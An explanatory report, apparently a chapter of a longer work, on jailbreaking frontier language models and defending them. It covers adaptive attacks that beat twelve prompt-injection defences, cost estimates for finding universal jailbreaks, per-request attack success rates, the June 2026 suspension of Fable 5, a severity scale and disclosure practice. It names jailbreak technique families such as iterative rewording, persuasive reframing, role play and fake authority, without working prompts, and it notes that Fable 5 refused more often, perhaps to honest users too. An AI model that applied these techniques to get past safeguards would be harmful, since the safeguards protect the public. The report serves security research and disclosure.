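In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested twelve published defences with attacks designed against each one (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). The designers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested them with fixed lists of old attacks or automated attacks that took no account of the defence.

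The table shows the highest success rate the automated attacks reached. Where the researchers reported only that an attack beat the defence in every case, it shows that instead.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text in the prompt | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
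| RPO | Adds protective text chosen by an automated search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Retrains the model to disrupt harmful replies | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case |
| Meta-SecAlign | Also trains on the reply an attacker wants | 96% |
| Protect AI's detector | Classifies inputs | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies inputs | Over 90% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | Over 90% |
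| PIGuard | Classifies inputs | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a second model from a secret task | Every case |
| MELON | Repeats the work without the user's request and compares the actions | 95% |

Some of these defences had done very well in earlier tests. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks. Meta-SecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same set of tool-using tasks where the adaptive attack reached 96%. StruQ had stopped nearly all handwritten attacks, though not those found by automated search.

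The twelve figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers followed each defence's own test procedure and so used different tasks. The figures also don't show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, in most tests, knowledge of the defence. In the tests against detectors, the attack program also received the detector's confidence score, whereas a customer typing into the grocer's chat box would see only a reply or a refusal.

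MELON depends partly on attackers not knowing its hidden instructions, but this secrecy offered limited protection. An attack designed without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and knowledge of its design raised the success rate to 95%.

The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario, even with limited information about the system. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while at least one participant succeeded in every case. A system can therefore pass an automated test and still be vulnerable to human attackers. The figures do not show that a typical person would beat the program, because they compare it with the combined efforts of a crowd.

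Nasr and colleagues concluded that training on a fixed set of attacks does not protect against new ones. In earlier work on image classifiers, training helped when it kept searching for new attacks as the model learned. OpenAI's later IH-Challenge training took a similar approach. It cut human attackers' success rate by about two thirds, which left it far above the near-zero rates in the older papers.

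The researchers still saw some value in detectors, because they are easy to install and they stop careless attackers. The results are weaker evidence about the largest commercial systems, since three of the four detectors tested were small classifiers and no team updated the prompts or the retrained models after each attack.

### What it costs to find a way through

If determined attackers can beat most defences, it is useful to measure how much effort they need. Testers of Anthropic's classifiers took almost four times as long to find a universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier as for the earlier design, which is one sign of progress, though they found only one. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute reported, in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, what they believe is the first fully automated attack to develop universal jailbreaks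 against Anthropic's classifiers. Hours of expert work therefore measure only part of the effort, because a program can do some of the search.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, tried to express the cost in dollars. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

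They began with 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the forbidden request, for example inside a role play or a document with gaps to fill. Another 21, such as claims of authority or invented earlier exchanges, support the request. Of the rest, 17 disguise text or turn it into another medium, and six are fixed follow-up messages.

The researchers adapted the techniques instead of copying the prompts, because they expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared attacks. In the grocer's case, blocking one crossword prompt would not stop a new prompt built on the same idea.

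The techniques can form more than a hundred million combinations. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced attacker on their team put together another 500. They first tried all 1,500 on each model with eight forbidden requests in each area. They tested combinations that succeeded on at least half of these on 24 new requests, and tested those that passed again on the full set of 72. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak for an area if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set.

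| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert mostly exploited the same weak areas as the random search, but left out techniques that added little or made the attack worse.

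The $14,000 figure from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower limit, not the price of a jailbreak that anyone found. A sample can contain no working combinations even when some exist. If three in every 1,000 possible combinations worked on Fable 5, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time.

The counts are also low because the researchers excluded attacks that adjust to a model's replies, which would cost too much to run on every request. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Their automatic judges missed 23.6% of the successes that people identified in a sample of 600 replies, and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so there may have been more universal jailbreaks among the 1,500 combinations than the table shows.

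The dollar figures may be too low for attackers who don't already have FAR.AI's software, because they exclude the cost of building it. This affects the amounts more than the comparison between models, because the same cost is excluded for every model.

Timm and colleagues checked whether replies were relevant, specific and usable, but not whether they were accurate. Earlier studies had found that jailbreaks often make answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that this effect disappears as models become more capable. They therefore advise developers not to rely on it.

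A new version can improve in one area but not in others. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on xAI's Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, including explosives and hacking, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. The random search found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 overall.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, also resisted every combination. FAR.AI attributes the strength of the best safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers to ChatGPT Agent that July. The defences that would close the gaps in the weaker models are public and already in use elsewhere, so those gaps seem to be due more to a lack of investment than to a lack of knowledge.

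One company's patches also achieve less when other companies have weaker safeguards. Someone Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5. This matters less when the strongest model can do something the others can't.

### Individual requests on Fable 5

People could still get forbidden answers from Fable 5 despite FAR.AI's zero. Franco (2026), who leads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested it on 7,826 harmful requests in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* and found hundreds of successes. He first compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, and added the newer Fable 5.1 some months later.

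An uncensored open model wrote the attacks. Five models from different companies then judged the apparent successes, and Franco counted a success only if at least four of them agreed.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that tries and prunes many rewordings (TAP) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals (PAIR) | 7.7% | 4.7% | – |
| One persuasive rewording (PAP) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
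| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |

The tests of repeated rewriting covered only part of the request set, and a different part for each model, so they are a poor basis for comparing the two models.

The last row shows that developers have dealt well with familiar forms of token smuggling. In 46,956 attempts on Fable 5, Base64, ciphers, split words and well-known role-play templates produced only 17 confirmed successes. But plain rewordings revised in response to refusals still worked, often at the first step of the search. The rewordings that worked gave the request a new setting, such as professional training or research, and left its words readable.

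Some of the apparent disagreement between the two studies of Fable 5 comes from their different methods. FAR.AI looked for a single technique that would work on three quarters of the requests in a dangerous area, while Franco counted each request separately. His requests also went well beyond weapons to include subjects such as misinformation and medical advice. In cybersecurity, where Anthropic had set an unusually wide safety margin, TAP and PAP together succeeded in 0.28% of attempts on Fable 5, compared with 9.24% on Opus 4.8.

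Part of Fable 5's advantage came from replying less often. It replied to 56.1% of the TAP and PAP attempts, while Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0%. Among the attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded at almost the same rate on both models, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. Not replying is a good defence against harmful requests, but the test included only harmful requests, so it didn't measure how many honest users would also have received no reply.

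Surprisingly, the newer Fable 5.1 did worse. Over TAP and PAP together, 8.19% of attempts against it succeeded, three times the 2.72% for Fable 5. Most of the increase came from PAP, which rewords a request once and uses no feedback. But for requests that endanger children, TAP's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. An update can therefore strengthen a model's defenses on one subject and weaken them on another, as apparently happened with Grok.

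The size of the change is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised every success rate, but some fell. His argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since the new attacker might just be better at persuasion. Testing the new attacker against the older Fable 5 would settle this, but Franco had not done so.

The judges also differed widely, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash confirming 20% of the apparent successes it reviewed and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro confirming 66.5%. Requiring all five judges to agree lowered the combined rates to 0.82% for Fable 5 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1, so the absolute rates depend heavily on the rule. Fable 5 remained the most resistant of the three models under every rule Franco tried.

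### The suspension of Fable 5

A jailbreak report led to the withdrawal of two models in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

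The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to find flaws in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

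The government's case is known mainly from news reports. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met White House officials soon after the discovery, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. CyberScoop reported that the administration reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

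David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, blamed Anthropic. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*, he wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The same article cites a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence supported the suspicion.

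Anthropic denied that the method had given anyone a dangerous new ability, though it did not dispute that the method got past a safeguard. In its later tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 (an open model from a Chinese company) found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated. The company said the episode fell within its safety margin.

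Security expert Katie Moussouris, who later criticised the new classifier for slowing defenders down, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the research (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The researchers had asked the questions a normal defender would ask. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

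Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and it chose the reviewer. But the company's claim about other models is specific enough for outsiders to check, and Moussouris's later criticism suggests she was not simply taking Anthropic's side. The government published no comparable evidence. Judging by the public evidence, the narrow finding looks like a weak reason to withdraw a model worldwide, though officials may have known of uses they did not disclose.

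Anthropic patched the behaviour anyway. It says the stricter classifier that Moussouris criticised blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

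The 99% figure applies to one technique. Peng and colleagues' experiment suggests that such a fix may also stop close variants of the attack, but Anthropic gave no figure for them. The classifier blocks a type of request that defenders make every day, so it may stop variants mainly by blocking that whole type of work, including the defenders' own.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

The dispute arose partly because developers and officials had no common way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

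Four scores determine the level. Capability gain measures how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with tools already available. Breadth measures how many targets or types of attack the technique works for. Ease of weaponisation measures the effort and skill needed to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability measures how easily someone could obtain the technique.

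If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise, the reviewers add up the four scores to find a provisional level. They can't lower this level, but they can raise it, for example if no fix will be available soon or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another.

Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else would have been severe. The same jailbreak producing the same answer would rate CJS-0 today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

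By this standard, Amazon's finding would also rate CJS-0, however simple the method, if Anthropic is right that other models could do the same work. The White House, by contrast, reportedly treated the bypass itself as the danger. That view has some logic, since a safeguard that fails on a harmless task might also fail on a harmful one, but a report of a harmless failure does not establish that it would.

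The capability score compares the jailbroken model with whatever else is available, including other AI models. If several companies release capable models with poor safeguards, the same jailbreak of a well-defended model will score lower. The lower score correctly reflects what the attacker gains, but it could also lead a developer to patch less urgently just as the general danger is growing.

People can also disagree about the scores because each one is a judgment. A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to score them low. The rule that reviewers can only raise the provisional level helps little if the first scores are too low, so outside reviewers would need access to the prompts and replies.

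### Disclosure

Outsiders had little chance to judge the Fable 5 case in June. Amazon's report was not public, Anthropic says it received no written details with the order, and the best-informed independent opinion came from a reviewer the company had approached. A standard procedure would have given the developer and the government the same evidence before either had to act.

Anthropic has since promised parts of such a procedure. It opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It says it will begin deploying provisional countermeasures against the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the resulting safeguards for independent testing.

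Rewards and clear reporting channels make it more likely that a developer hears of a jailbreak before a criminal uses it. They work less well if only that developer learns the details, because an attack on one model may also work on another. So Microsoft's researchers told five companies about Crescendo before publishing it. FAR.AI likewise sent the companies an unredacted version of its leaderboard before publication. It left the working prompts out of the public version and offers the full one on request to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers.

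Nasr and colleagues published more, including examples of successful attacks. They accepted that others could misuse their work, but thought it more dangerous to leave developers relying on defences that only appeared to work. They also asked researchers who propose a defence to release its code and give people an easy way to attack it.

How much to publish depends partly on whether a patch exists. Details of an unpatched attack on a commercial model help attackers immediately, and most readers can't fix it. After the patch, other researchers need enough detail to write their own variants and check whether the developer has blocked more than the original wording. FAR.AI's compromise lets qualified people make that check, but FAR.AI decides who is qualified.
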